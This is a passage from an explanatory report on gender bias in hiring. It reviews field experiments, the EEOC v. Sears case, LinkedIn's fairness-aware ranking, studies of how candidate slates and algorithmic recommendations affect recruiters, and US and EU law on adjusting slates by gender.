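Bias against women may also have declined. In *On the trajectory of discrimination*, Schaerer and colleagues (2023) analysed 361,645 applications from 85 field experiments between 1976 and 2020. Discrimination against women in male-dominated and mixed jobs had faded by the end of the period and may have reversed slightly. Discrimination against men in female-dominated jobs hardly changed. Scientists and members of the public who forecast the results overestimated the remaining bias against women.

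These findings can be reconciled because Galos and Coppock measured how bias differs between occupations, while Schaerer and colleagues tracked its level over time. If employers in every occupation became more favourable to women by the same amount, the line relating bias to the share of women would move up without becoming flatter. It would cross zero at a share below 37%, so the 1.4-point penalty may be larger than the one a woman faces today in an occupation that is 20% women.

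A more recent analysis covers only the United States. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, combined 37 experiments with 243,202 applications. They found no significant gender gap overall, but the gap again varied with women's share of the occupation. An occupation's pay, prestige and skill level did not predict the gap. The table converts some of their results into women's reply rate divided by men's:

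| Occupation | Women's rate over men's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 2.14 | 1.49 to 3.06 |
| Administrative jobs | 1.36 | 1.14 to 1.65 |
| Information technology | 1.05 | 0.92 to 1.21 |
| Maintenance | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.16 |
| Engineers | 0.63 | 0.34 to 1.19 |

There is strong evidence that women have an advantage in nursing. In maintenance and engineering, the estimates favour men, but each interval includes 1, so the evidence of bias against women there comes mainly from the trend across occupations. Information technology, the nearest category to software development, shows no clear bias either way. The trend held for White applicants but not for Black applicants, so Black women did not get the advantage that White women had in female-dominated jobs.

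An average near zero can also hide large differences between companies. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's largest companies. Employers contacted 24% of applicants, and on average they contacted women and men equally often. But the gap between women and men varied across companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, and bias favored women about as much as it favored men. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly 60% of the contacts that applicants lost because of their gender.

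Even with that much data, Kline and colleagues could confidently identify only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women. A gap of 2.7 points around a contact rate of 24% gives an impact ratio of about 0.89, which is hard to detect with several hundred applications per company. The gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran the companies' hiring websites, so screening software probably didn't cause the differences. That finding predates the spread of language models in hiring.

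### Evidence from academic hiring

In universities, the employer's own hiring steps seem to favour women. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science* (2023), Ceci, Kahn and Williams, who had previously disagreed about the subject, reviewed research from 2000 to 2020 together to settle what the evidence supported. They concluded that women had an advantage in hiring for tenure-track jobs, which can become permanent. They found parity in grant funding, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, but bias against women in teaching ratings and salaries, though the salary bias was smaller than people often claim.

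An earlier report by the National Research Council (2010) shows how this can happen alongside a large gap. In chemistry at major research universities, women were 32% of people with new doctorates, 18% of applicants for tenure-track jobs, 25% of those interviewed and 29% of those offered a job. The odds ratios for women relative to men are roughly 0.47 for applying, 1.52 for being interviewed and 1.23 for being offered a job. Women were much less likely to apply, but those who did were more likely to advance at each stage, either because departments favoured them or because they were stronger candidates on average.

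Critics have questioned some of the experimental evidence behind the hiring conclusion. In a 2015 study by Williams and Ceci, professors preferred a woman to an equally qualified man by about two to one, but they were choosing between short descriptions of hypothetical, outstanding candidates. In a 2012 experiment by Moss-Racusin and colleagues, science professors rated an application for a laboratory manager's job higher when it had a man's name. The application was deliberately less impressive than those in the 2015 study. One plausible explanation for the different results is that bias against women has more effect when a candidate's merits are unclear, although the jobs were also very different.

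### How much of an occupational gap the experiments can explain

Discrimination of the size measured in these experiments is probably too small to produce most occupational gaps directly. If women make up 47% of the workforce but 20% of an occupation, the odds ratio is 0.28. Discrimination with an odds ratio of 0.93 at each step would take about 17 successive steps to produce that gap. This supports employers' claim that most of the gap arises elsewhere.

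However, the calculation relies on experiments that measure only the first reply, so it misses bias in interviews, pay and promotion. Because the applicants are fictitious, the method also suits entry-level jobs better than senior ones. Researchers write all the applications themselves, so they can't count women who never applied because they expected to be rejected.

### How Sears defended its hiring

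The best-known court case about a pipeline explanation mainly concerned women's interest in the jobs. The EEOC accused the retailer Sears of discriminating against women between 1973 and 1980 in commission sales jobs, which usually involved expensive goods such as appliances, furnaces and roofing. Sears replied that fewer women wanted the jobs or were qualified for them.

After a 135-day trial, the district court ruled for Sears in 1986. In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sears, Roebuck & Company* (1988), a divided Seventh Circuit upheld that ruling.

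The EEOC first had to work out who had applied, because the application form did not distinguish commission sales from other sales jobs. Its statistical expert took 33,000 rejected applications from 33 stores and, together with the people Sears had hired, counted everyone who hadn't asked only for nonsales work. He then adjusted for the job applied for, age, education and three kinds of experience. The expected share of women among full-time hires depended heavily on the method:

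| Comparison group | Expected share of women | Women per man |
|---|---|---|
| All sales applicants | 61.1% | 1.57 |
| Adjusted with a regression | 49.5% | 0.98 |
| Adjusted by comparing people with the same combination of characteristics | 37.2% | 0.59 |

Women's actual share of these hires rose from 9.9% in 1972 to 31.1%, or 0.45 women per man, in 1975. This gives a 1975 impact ratio of 0.29 against all sales applicants and 0.76 against the most adjusted group. These ratios are rough because the expected shares cover all of 1973 to 1980. Differences between the applicants explained much of the gap, but the EEOC argued that a statistically significant part remained.

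Sears attacked the assumption that the women and men in the pool were equally interested and qualified, rather than offering its own regression on the application records. Store managers testified that they had tried to recruit women into commission sales with limited success. Staff surveys suggested that saleswomen were happier than salesmen in jobs without commission, and witnesses said that many women disliked the competition and financial risk of commission work. The women in the EEOC's pool were also younger and less educated on average than the men, and less likely to have sold on commission.

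The EEOC produced no woman who said Sears had turned her down for one of these jobs. It argued that a few individual stories would mean little among 47,000 hires and promotions, but the Seventh Circuit thought even a few examples would have helped.

Some evidence went against the pipeline explanation. At two locations, Sears had asked applicants to rate their interest and experience. According to the EEOC, women were about 40% of those who rated themselves most ready to sell home improvements, but 1.7% of the full-time hires in that line in 1973 and never more than 10.5% afterwards. The courts gave the ratings little weight because they covered only two locations and the last few years of the period. A company manual described a commission salesperson as having "considerable vigor," and one test asked applicants whether they had played on a football team. The trial judge found no evidence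 that either had kept women out.

The evidence most awkward for Sears concerned its own changes to the job. Until 1977, sales staff received a weekly advance and could lose part of it if their commissions fell short. Sears then introduced a small salary plus a lower commission, partly to attract women, and offered more part-time work. The court accepted that women became more willing to sell on commission over the decade because of these changes, better day care and the example of successful saleswomen. Women's low interest had therefore been partly a response to how Sears designed the job.

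The majority recognised that a lack of opportunity might have caused the lack of interest, which it called "a chicken-egg problem", and again pointed to the missing witnesses. Judge Cudahy, who dissented on this part, agreed that their absence had badly damaged the EEOC's case. But he thought the courts had barely considered the employer's role in shaping applicants' interests, and had accepted the kind of stereotype that Title VII was meant to combat. He also noted that several of the EEOC's adjustments, such as those for experience, already accounted for some differences in interest.

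Legal scholars have criticised the wider use of this defence. Schultz and Petterson, in *Race, Gender, Work, and Choice*, examined cases from 1967 to 1989 and argued that courts applied a double standard, treating claims of low interest differently in race cases than in sex cases. Schultz (2014), in *Taking Sex Discrimination Seriously*, traces a longer history of officials defending inequality as a product of natural differences between women and men.

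*Sears* is a narrower precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeals court reviewed only whether the trial judge's findings were clearly wrong, so it didn't decide for itself how interested women were in the jobs. But it confirmed that an employer may rebut a statistical case with testimony and surveys, without producing better statistics.

The defence is also weaker for a typical screening tool. The people in the EEOC's pool had expressed an interest in sales in general, whereas someone who applies for a particular vacancy has shown an interest in that job. In the technical company's case, low interest could explain the fall from 22% of qualified people to 18% of applicants. It can hardly explain the fall from 18% to 15% at screening. (It could matter more for a search tool that ranks people who haven't applied.)

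### Free choices and constrained ones

The largest drop in women's share in the company's figures is from 47% of the workforce to 22% of the qualified pool. People disagree about whether such a drop is a problem. Some argue that women and men want different things on average, so equal freedom will produce unequal shares. Others argue that expected discrimination, long working hours and social norms have already narrowed the options women choose from. In *Different but Equal*, Housh (2022) takes the second view and blames long-standing prejudices that survive even though the law has removed formal barriers.

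*Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009) combined vocational interest test results from about half a million people. On average, men preferred working with things and women preferred working with people, with a gap of 0.93 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, about 82% of men have a stronger preference for things over people than the average woman does. A difference that large could lead far more men than women to apply for engineering courses, even if no employer discriminated.

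Women and men also differ in their preferences about working conditions. Wiswall and Zafar (2018), in *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, asked students at New York University to choose between hypothetical jobs. Women were willing to give up about 7% of their salary for the option to work part-time, compared with about 1% for men. The students' stated preferences also helped predict the jobs they later took.

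These studies measure what people want as adults, after families, schools and employers have had years to influence them. They can't show what the same people would have wanted in other circumstances. A woman who expects to do most of the childcare has a good reason to value part-time work, and her preference can be sincere and still depend on that expectation.

Women received about 37% of US bachelor's degrees in computer science in the mid-1980s but about 18% around 2010. This drop is hard to explain by fixed preferences alone, because innate interests could not have changed that much in 25 years. These figures don't establish what caused the decline, though, and it happened while many formal barriers to women were falling.

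Stronger evidence comes from cases where one condition changed suddenly. In *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, Kuhn and Shen (2023) studied a Chinese job board that had let employers request a man or a woman. When the site removed these requests, women's share of callbacks for jobs that had asked for men rose by 61%, mainly because many more women applied and employers treated them surprisingly well. Before the change, an employer could have truthfully reported that few women applied for those jobs, even though its own request for men was part of the reason.

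People also state different preferences depending on who might see their answers. In *'Acting Wife'* (2017), Bursztyn, Fujiwara and Pallais gave new business students a questionnaire about their career goals. Single women who thought classmates would see their answers asked for about $18,000 less in salary than those who expected privacy, and said they were willing to travel less and work shorter hours. Other students' answers didn't change in this way. A staff survey like those at Sears could therefore underestimate women's ambitions if employees doubt that their answers are private.

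The evidence partly supports both views. Men's and women's average interests differ enough that a 50% benchmark is a poor guide to who wants a job today. But their choices also respond enough to circumstances that an employer shouldn't treat the current number of female applicants as a natural limit. How much of the 68% each view explains is unknown and probably varies between occupations.

At screening, the dispute barely matters. However freely women chose their training, those who apply are entitled to the same treatment as men.

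### Why the occupational share cannot settle the question

The technical company might try to avoid the whole argument by comparing itself with the occupation. If women hold 14% of the jobs in the occupation and make up 14% of its hires, the representation gap is zero. But very different histories could have produced that 14%, assuming that women and men leave the occupation at the same rate:

| | Employers have no effect | Every employer resembles this company |
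|---|---|---|
| Women's share of qualified people | 14% | 22% |
| Combined odds ratio for recruitment and selection | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Women's share of the occupation | 14% | 14% |

In the right-hand column, all employers lose women when they recruit and select, so each one looks normal next to the others. Using the occupational share to clear any of them would be circular, because their past decisions helped produce that share. Galos and Coppock expect the share to predict bias for the same reason. They think the forces that made women scarce in an occupation are still affecting applicants. They don't claim that the scarcity itself causes employers to discriminate.

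The Seventh Circuit accepted a version of this point even while ruling for Sears. It agreed that comparing an employer's recent hires with the existing national workforce can mislead, because that workforce reflects 20 or 30 years of hiring and can hide past discrimination. It cited an earlier decision that an employer can't defend itself by showing that "not everyone else is in compliance with the law."

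A gap from parity can also make a company look discriminatory when it isn't. If another company recruited from the same qualified pool, attracted women and men in proportion to their numbers there, and selected them at equal rates, 22% of its hires would be women. That is 25 points below women's share of the workforce. An auditor who inferred discrimination from that gap would be blaming the company for a difference that arose before it advertised the job.

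An auditor needs evidence from outside the occupation's own hiring to tell these histories apart. Degree and licence records can show whether women's share of trained people is closer to 14% or 22%, although they also reflect any unfairness in education. If it is closer to 22%, recruitment or selection may be putting women at a disadvantage, or women may be choosing other work. Paired tests and selection rates among qualified applicants can then show whether this company's tool is part of the cause.

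## Deciding which mix of candidates recruiters see

When tests show that a tool ranks qualified women too low, the employer has to decide which candidates recruiters should see instead. An employer with a sound tool may have to make the same decision if it wants recruiters to consider more women.

Suppose a recruiter searches for a software developer, 1,000 profiles match, and 250 of them belong to women. The recruiter will read only the first 20. The table compares four candidate slates, with an invented result for the unadjusted ranking:

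| Slate of 20 | Women shown | Women's chance of appearing over men's |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking left alone | 3 | 0.53 |
| Matches the occupation (20%) | 4 | 0.75 |
| Matches the profiles found (25%) | 5 | 1.00 |
| Equal numbers | 10 | 3.00 |

If five women are expected on a slate, a single slate with three is only 1.0 standard deviation below expectation, so it proves nothing about the tool. An average of three women per slate over 50 separate searches would be 7.4 standard deviations below expectation.

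### The case for each slate

Leaving the ranking alone makes sense if the scores predict performance equally well for women and men. Moving a woman from 21st place to 20th would then replace a man with a slightly weaker candidate. But if the model learned its scores from recruiters who overlooked women, the unadjusted ranking reproduces that bias. An employer should therefore test the ranking before deciding to leave it alone.

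If the share of women among the candidates shown to recruiters matches their share among the profiles a search finds, women and men in those results have the same chance of being seen. This approach assumes that the women and men who match a search are about equally suitable, and that any difference in their average scores is mostly error. That assumption is more plausible for search results than for a whole applicant pool, because everyone in the results already meets the recruiter's criteria. How closely the results match the pool of people who are actually qualified depends on how good those criteria are.

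Matching the occupational base rate would reduce women's chances in this example, because the search found a higher share of women than the occupation has. An employer that can count the matching profiles has little reason to use the base rate as a target. A fixed target of 20% would also tend to keep the occupation at 20%. The base rate is more useful as a check on the search. If women made up only 10% of the matching profiles, the recruiter should find out which search term excluded the other women.

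Showing equal numbers of women and men gives the recruiter a real choice between them. But each woman would then be three times as likely to be shown as each man, and there may not be enough qualified women for every employer to show equal numbers.

### LinkedIn's representative ranking

The best-documented attempt to match the profiles found is LinkedIn's "representative ranking," which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. It works in four steps:

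1. A search engine finds the profiles that match the recruiter's criteria.
2. Machine-learning models score each profile by how likely it is to lead to a successful hire.
3. The system calculates women's and men's shares of all the matching profiles and uses these as target shares.
4. It rebuilds the list from the top, keeping each gender close to its target at every position.

For the last step, let *p* be a gender's target share. Among the first *k* names, that gender must have at least *p* × *k* places, rounded down, and at most *p* × *k*, rounded up. At each position, if either gender is about to fall below its minimum, the system adds that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that hasn't reached its maximum.

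With a 25% target for women, women take places 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 if every man scores higher than every woman, and places 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 if every woman scores higher than every man. The first 20 names include five women either way, and the scores shift the women's places by only three. But a recruiter who reads only the first three names might see no women, and with a 5% target the first woman may not appear until 20th place.

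LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing a random half of them the re-ranked results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages recruiters sent, and the number candidates accepted, did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all users of its Recruiter product.

Geyik and colleagues also report the *skew*, the logarithm of a gender's actual share divided by its target share. For the worse-off gender in the top 100 results, the average skew improved from −0.259 to −0.011. With natural logarithms, as in the paper's definition, that gender went from about 77% of its target to about 99%. (The paper's worked example appears to use base-10 logarithms, which would make the starting point about 55%.)

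The test shows that LinkedIn could change the mix of candidates without making recruiters send fewer messages, but not that recruiters hired more women. The method also uses whatever criteria the recruiter enters. If a recruiter adds an unnecessary requirement that removes half the women, the target falls too, and the slate still counts as representative.

The designers choose the target share of women. The same algorithm could produce a slate that matches the share of women in the occupation or one that is half women, so a vendor's claim that its ranking is "representative" means little until the vendor names the comparison group.

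### How LinkedIn later defined fairness

Four years later, LinkedIn's staff gave a different account in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which divides fairness into "equal AI treatment" and "product equity."

Equal treatment here means *predictive parity*, where women and men with the same score are equally likely to have a good outcome. In a LinkedIn product that suggests people to connect with, women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was scoring women too low.

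Predictive parity doesn't require any particular share of women. A slate with three women out of 20 satisfies it if a given score predicts the same chance of a good outcome for women and men. If a good outcome means that a recruiter contacted the candidate, recruiters' own preferences become part of the standard.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues treat representative ranking as a way to pursue more equal outcomes, which they class under product equity, and they exclude affirmative action from their corrections for algorithmic bias. They accept that predictive parity may preserve the status quo and call this a conscious choice. To find qualified people the model misses, they suggest using a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to show candidates the model has too little data on.

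LinkedIn launched another product equity measure, the "diversity nudge," in August 2022, according to *Corporate America is still too male* (Thier, 2022). The nudge alerts recruiters when their search results are unbalanced and suggests broader criteria or additional skills. It can bring in qualified women whom the search missed, which re-ranking cannot do because it only rearranges people who already match. The nudge also doesn't move anyone up or down because of gender, but recruiters can ignore it.

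In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. They never saw a diversity nudge. They examined representation most closely in searches based on real job postings. In nearly all of these, women made up a smaller share of the top 25 results than of the full list. The gap had mostly disappeared by about the 75th to 100th place.

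The researchers interpret this pattern as a sign that some gender-based re-ranking is still in use. The pattern is weak evidence for that, because a long enough extract from any list resembles the whole list. Six of their eight most complete searches returned fewer than 200 people, so the top 100 included more than half of the people found.

The evidence for a shortfall at the top is stronger. At every cut-off from 25 to 100, the average skew for the worse-off gender was significantly worse than the −0.011 LinkedIn had reported. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women also dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 more often than men, by about seven percentage points on average.

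Behzad and colleagues used a cheaper version of LinkedIn's product that limits which profiles a recruiter can see, and inferred gender mostly from first names. Their results may not describe what a large employer sees, but they are a good reason for that employer to check the first page of its own results instead of relying on a 2018 test.

### What people choose from different slates

The mix of candidates matters only if it changes whom people pick. In 2019, Peng and colleagues tested whether it does with more than 4,900 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read eight fictional profiles for one of 14 occupations and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The profiles had similar education and experience, and the researchers randomly decided which had women's names and pronouns.

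For each occupation, the researchers showed slates of eight candidates to three separate groups of 100 participants. The slates were 25% women for one group, 50% for another, and 75% for the third. The researchers also tested slates that matched the occupation's real-world share of women, and slates based on how closely a language model's vocabulary associated each job with women or men. A slate of eight can't be 3% women, the share among plumbers, so they put one woman on some of the plumber slates and none on the rest.

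A participant who ignored gender would, on average, pick women in proportion to their share of the slate. The table shows some of the results for balanced slates. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the distance from 50% in standard deviations.

| Occupation | Women's share of the occupation | Women's share of picks | Standard deviations from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbers | 3.5% | 50% | −0.3 |
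| Urologists | 8.7% | 47% | −1.5 |
| Software engineers | 19.3% | 53% | +1.3 |
| Dermatologists | 48.9% | 45% | −2.6 |
| Obstetrician-gynaecologists | 57.0% | 60% | +5.4 |
| Nannies | 94.0% | 58% | +4.1 |

Participants showed no significant gender bias when choosing plumbers or software engineers, although both occupations are mostly male. They clearly favoured women as gynaecologists and nannies, and slightly favoured men as dermatologists. Of the 100 participants choosing gynaecologists, 16 picked four women; about one would be expected to do so by chance.

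Peng and colleagues also report a significant bias for urologists, but that result depends almost entirely on six participants who picked no women, when only one or two participants would be expected to do so. They tested for any unusual pattern in the picks, not only for a low average.

For software engineers, plumbers and several other occupations, participants also showed no significant bias when women made up 25% or 75% of the slate, and their picks roughly followed the mix they saw. In these jobs, whoever chooses the slate largely determines the share of women among the people recommended.

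For gynaecologists and nannies, the preference for women persisted with every slate, and it came mostly from female participants. In some other occupations, women's and men's preferences were opposite and cancelled out. The biases were not significant when the researchers looked only at each participant's first choice. Peng and colleagues suggest that people focus more on competence when picking one person, but there were also only a quarter as many picks to analyse.

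Peng and colleagues measure bias by comparing the gender mix of the candidates someone picks with that of the slate. By this measure, someone who picks two women and two men from a slate of six women and two men is biased against women, while someone who picks four men from a slate of eight men is unbiased. The results therefore can't show which slate is fair.

Balanced slates are also impractical for plumbers. The experiment shows that people would pick women plumbers if they saw equally good ones, but women are 3.1% of plumbers today, so an employer would need a pool of about 129 plumbers to find four women for one slate of eight.

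### Re-ranking when candidates are not equally qualified

Real candidates differ in experience as well as gender. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested LinkedIn's re-ranking method on profiles from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Its 1,079 participants each picked four of ten candidates for each of three jobs. Every list included three women, and TaskRabbit's original order placed most of them near the bottom.

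| Women's share of first choices | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

Re-ranking helped women in all three jobs, but so did putting the candidates in random order, so much of the benefit came from removing an order that had placed women low. The effect on all four picks was smaller. For example, the share of women picked for moving jobs rose from 23.3% to 28.5%.

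Re-ranking worked best when the women's profiles resembled the men's. It had less effect when the women had completed far fewer jobs, and little effect when participants were already choosing women and men at similar rates. Some participants applied their own ideas of fairness, favouring one gender for one job and making up for it in another. An employer that adjusts a slate may therefore add to a correction its recruiters are already making.

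The researchers chose lists with women near the bottom, so the gains are probably larger than an employer would see with a typical list.

### How recommendations change people's judgement

Some tools order a slate and also mark the candidates they recommend. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) studied how such recommendations affect people's own biases. Participants read eight real biographies with the stated occupation removed. Four came from the target occupation, such as surgeon, and four from an easily confused one, such as physician. Participants had to identify the four from the target occupation, alone or with a model's suggestions.

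One model was a neural network. The other used only the words in a biography and ignored their order, like the simplest model in *Bias in Bios*. The table gives the true positive rate gap in percentage points, where a negative number means women were recognised less often than men. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Who decided | Paralegals | Surgeons | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
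| People alone | +9* | −6 | +10* |
| Neural network alone | +11* | −7* | +3 |
| People with the neural network | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Word-based model alone | +23* | −16* | +4 |
| People with the word-based model | +15* | −16* | +7 |

Both models made people more accurate. For surgeons, people found 61% of the right biographies alone, 68% with the neural network and 74% with the word-based model. But the word-based model also passed on its bias against female surgeons, while people who used the neural network had no significant gap in any of the six occupations tested. (The paper's text describes the network itself as unbiased, but the published results show significant gaps in three occupations.)

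Participants were more willing to follow the word-based model even when it was wrong. For surgeons, they accepted 81% of its mistakes, compared with 65% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the word-based model's reasoning easier to understand. This is only a guess, because participants saw the same screen with both models and received no explanations.

Some of the differences may be noise. As a control, the researchers gave other participants random recommendations. These carry no information about gender, yet the gap for surgeons widened from −6 points to −13. The safest conclusion is that an employer can't predict how biased a recruiter using a tool will be by testing only the recruiter or only the tool.

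### Recruiters and software at a Danish job portal

Professional recruiters working on real vacancies provide better evidence. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check the recommendations before running their own searches, or skip them. The search results hid names, photographs and gender. The researchers then compared women's and men's chances of being contacted:

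| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance over men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone, if recruiters had contacted its top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked them, all contacts | 0.85 |
| – contacts picked from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| – contacts found in later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters corrected part of the software's skew. The ratio also rose from 0.73 for candidates they viewed to 0.85 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest lists.

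The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Recruiters decided for themselves when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry and how hard the job was to fill. The software's own ratio was 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters checked its recommendations and 0.70 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 for the vacancies where they skipped them. The model didn't change during the study, so this difference of about 0.03 presumably comes from the vacancies. It is most of the 0.04 advantage that recruiters had when they used the software. (The paper's text gives that advantage as 0.06, which is actually the figure for later searches.)

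The ratios also treat everyone with an online CV as a possible candidate for every job, so they would fall below 1 if Jobindex handled more vacancies for electricians than for nurses. Comparing people within the same job category reduces this problem, although the categories don't show who was qualified for a particular vacancy. Within categories, women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians, where women had about 19% of the CVs and would have received about 12% of the contacts. It was 0.73 in childcare and 2.43 for medical secretaries.

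Vacancies with a higher ratio for women did not get fewer positive replies from candidates. Jobindex has no data on whom employers hired, so the study can't show whether the differences lasted beyond the first contact.

### Legal limits on adjusting by gender

Every method that reserves places by gender moves some people down the list because of their sex. In the United States, Title VII protects men as well as women, including a man who loses 20th place to a woman this way. EEOC guidance from March 2025 lists placing people on a candidate slate, or excluding them from one, as a decision that can be discriminatory.

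An employer might argue that it adjusted the slate to avoid a disparate impact on women. The Supreme Court limited that defence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), after New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial gap in scores. The Court required a "strong basis in evidence" that the employer would otherwise have been liable, and held that a statistical gap alone was not enough. A slate having a smaller share of women than the occupation would be even weaker evidence. But the Court also accepted that employers may consider, before using a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. It is therefore much safer legally to remove a badly chosen requirement than to reorder the candidates it selected.

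The other possible defence is a voluntary affirmative action plan like the one the Court upheld in *Johnson*, but this defence is now less secure. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court also ruled that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. Vendors may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that claims against a maker of screening software could proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent.

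EU law allows more room for positive action, and its Court of Justice has decided several cases that resemble choices about slates:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women wherever women were under-represented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances.
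- In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a German state's rules that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in sectors where they were under-represented. It also accepted minimum shares for some temporary academic posts based on women's share of graduates and students in each subject.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a post to a less qualified woman.

*Badeck* is the most encouraging decision for an employer that wants to adjust a slate, because an interview only gives a candidate the chance to compete for the job. The court also approved a benchmark close to the qualified pool. A ranking algorithm that fills places automatically is harder to defend because nobody weighs the individual cases. LinkedIn's method, for example, adds the next woman when women are about to fall below their minimum, however far her score is below the next man's. These decisions all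 concerned public employers, and EU law permits positive action without requiring it, so a private employer also needs to check its national law.

### How corrections add up

Several modest corrections can together produce a large preference. In the search for a developer, a slate with equal numbers of women and men makes women three times as likely as men to appear. If the recruiter then prefers women as strongly as participants did for gynaecologists, picking women 60% of the time from a balanced slate, that ratio is multiplied by another 1.5, making women 4.5 times as likely as men to be picked.

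Telling a language model to favour women can add a further preference of unpredictable size. Fixed bonus points have a similar problem because they remain after the vendor has corrected the original bias. A target share taken from the matching profiles is safer because it limits over-representation of either gender on the slate. It doesn't control what recruiters do next, so an employer also needs to measure the result after recruiters decide.

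### Choosing, recording and reviewing a target

An employer can use the following procedure for each type of job:

1. **Test the original ranking.** Run a paired test, and compare qualified women with qualified men at the depth recruiters actually read. If neither test finds a meaningful gap, and the samples are large enough to detect one, leave the ranking alone.
2. **Fix the cause first.** Look for unnecessary requirements, narrow search terms and biased training data. Widening the search or hiding gender clues applies the same rule to everyone.
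3. **Choose the comparison group before seeing the slate.** Use qualified people for that job and place. Where no such figure exists, use the occupational share as a warning sign, never as a ceiling.
4. **Take legal advice before moving anyone because of sex.** A figure used only for monitoring carries much less risk than one that changes the ranking.
5. **Record the decision.** Write down the figure, its source and date, the reason for choosing it, who approved it and whether it affects the ranking. Keep the original and adjusted lists, so that a later auditor can see who moved.
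6. **Set a review date and a trigger.** With 25% women among the matching profiles, 50 unadjusted slates of 20 should include about 250 women. Fewer than 223 or more than 277 would be about two standard deviations away and worth investigating. Count the people contacted, interviewed and hired as well, and end any adjustment once the original ranking passes the tests without it.
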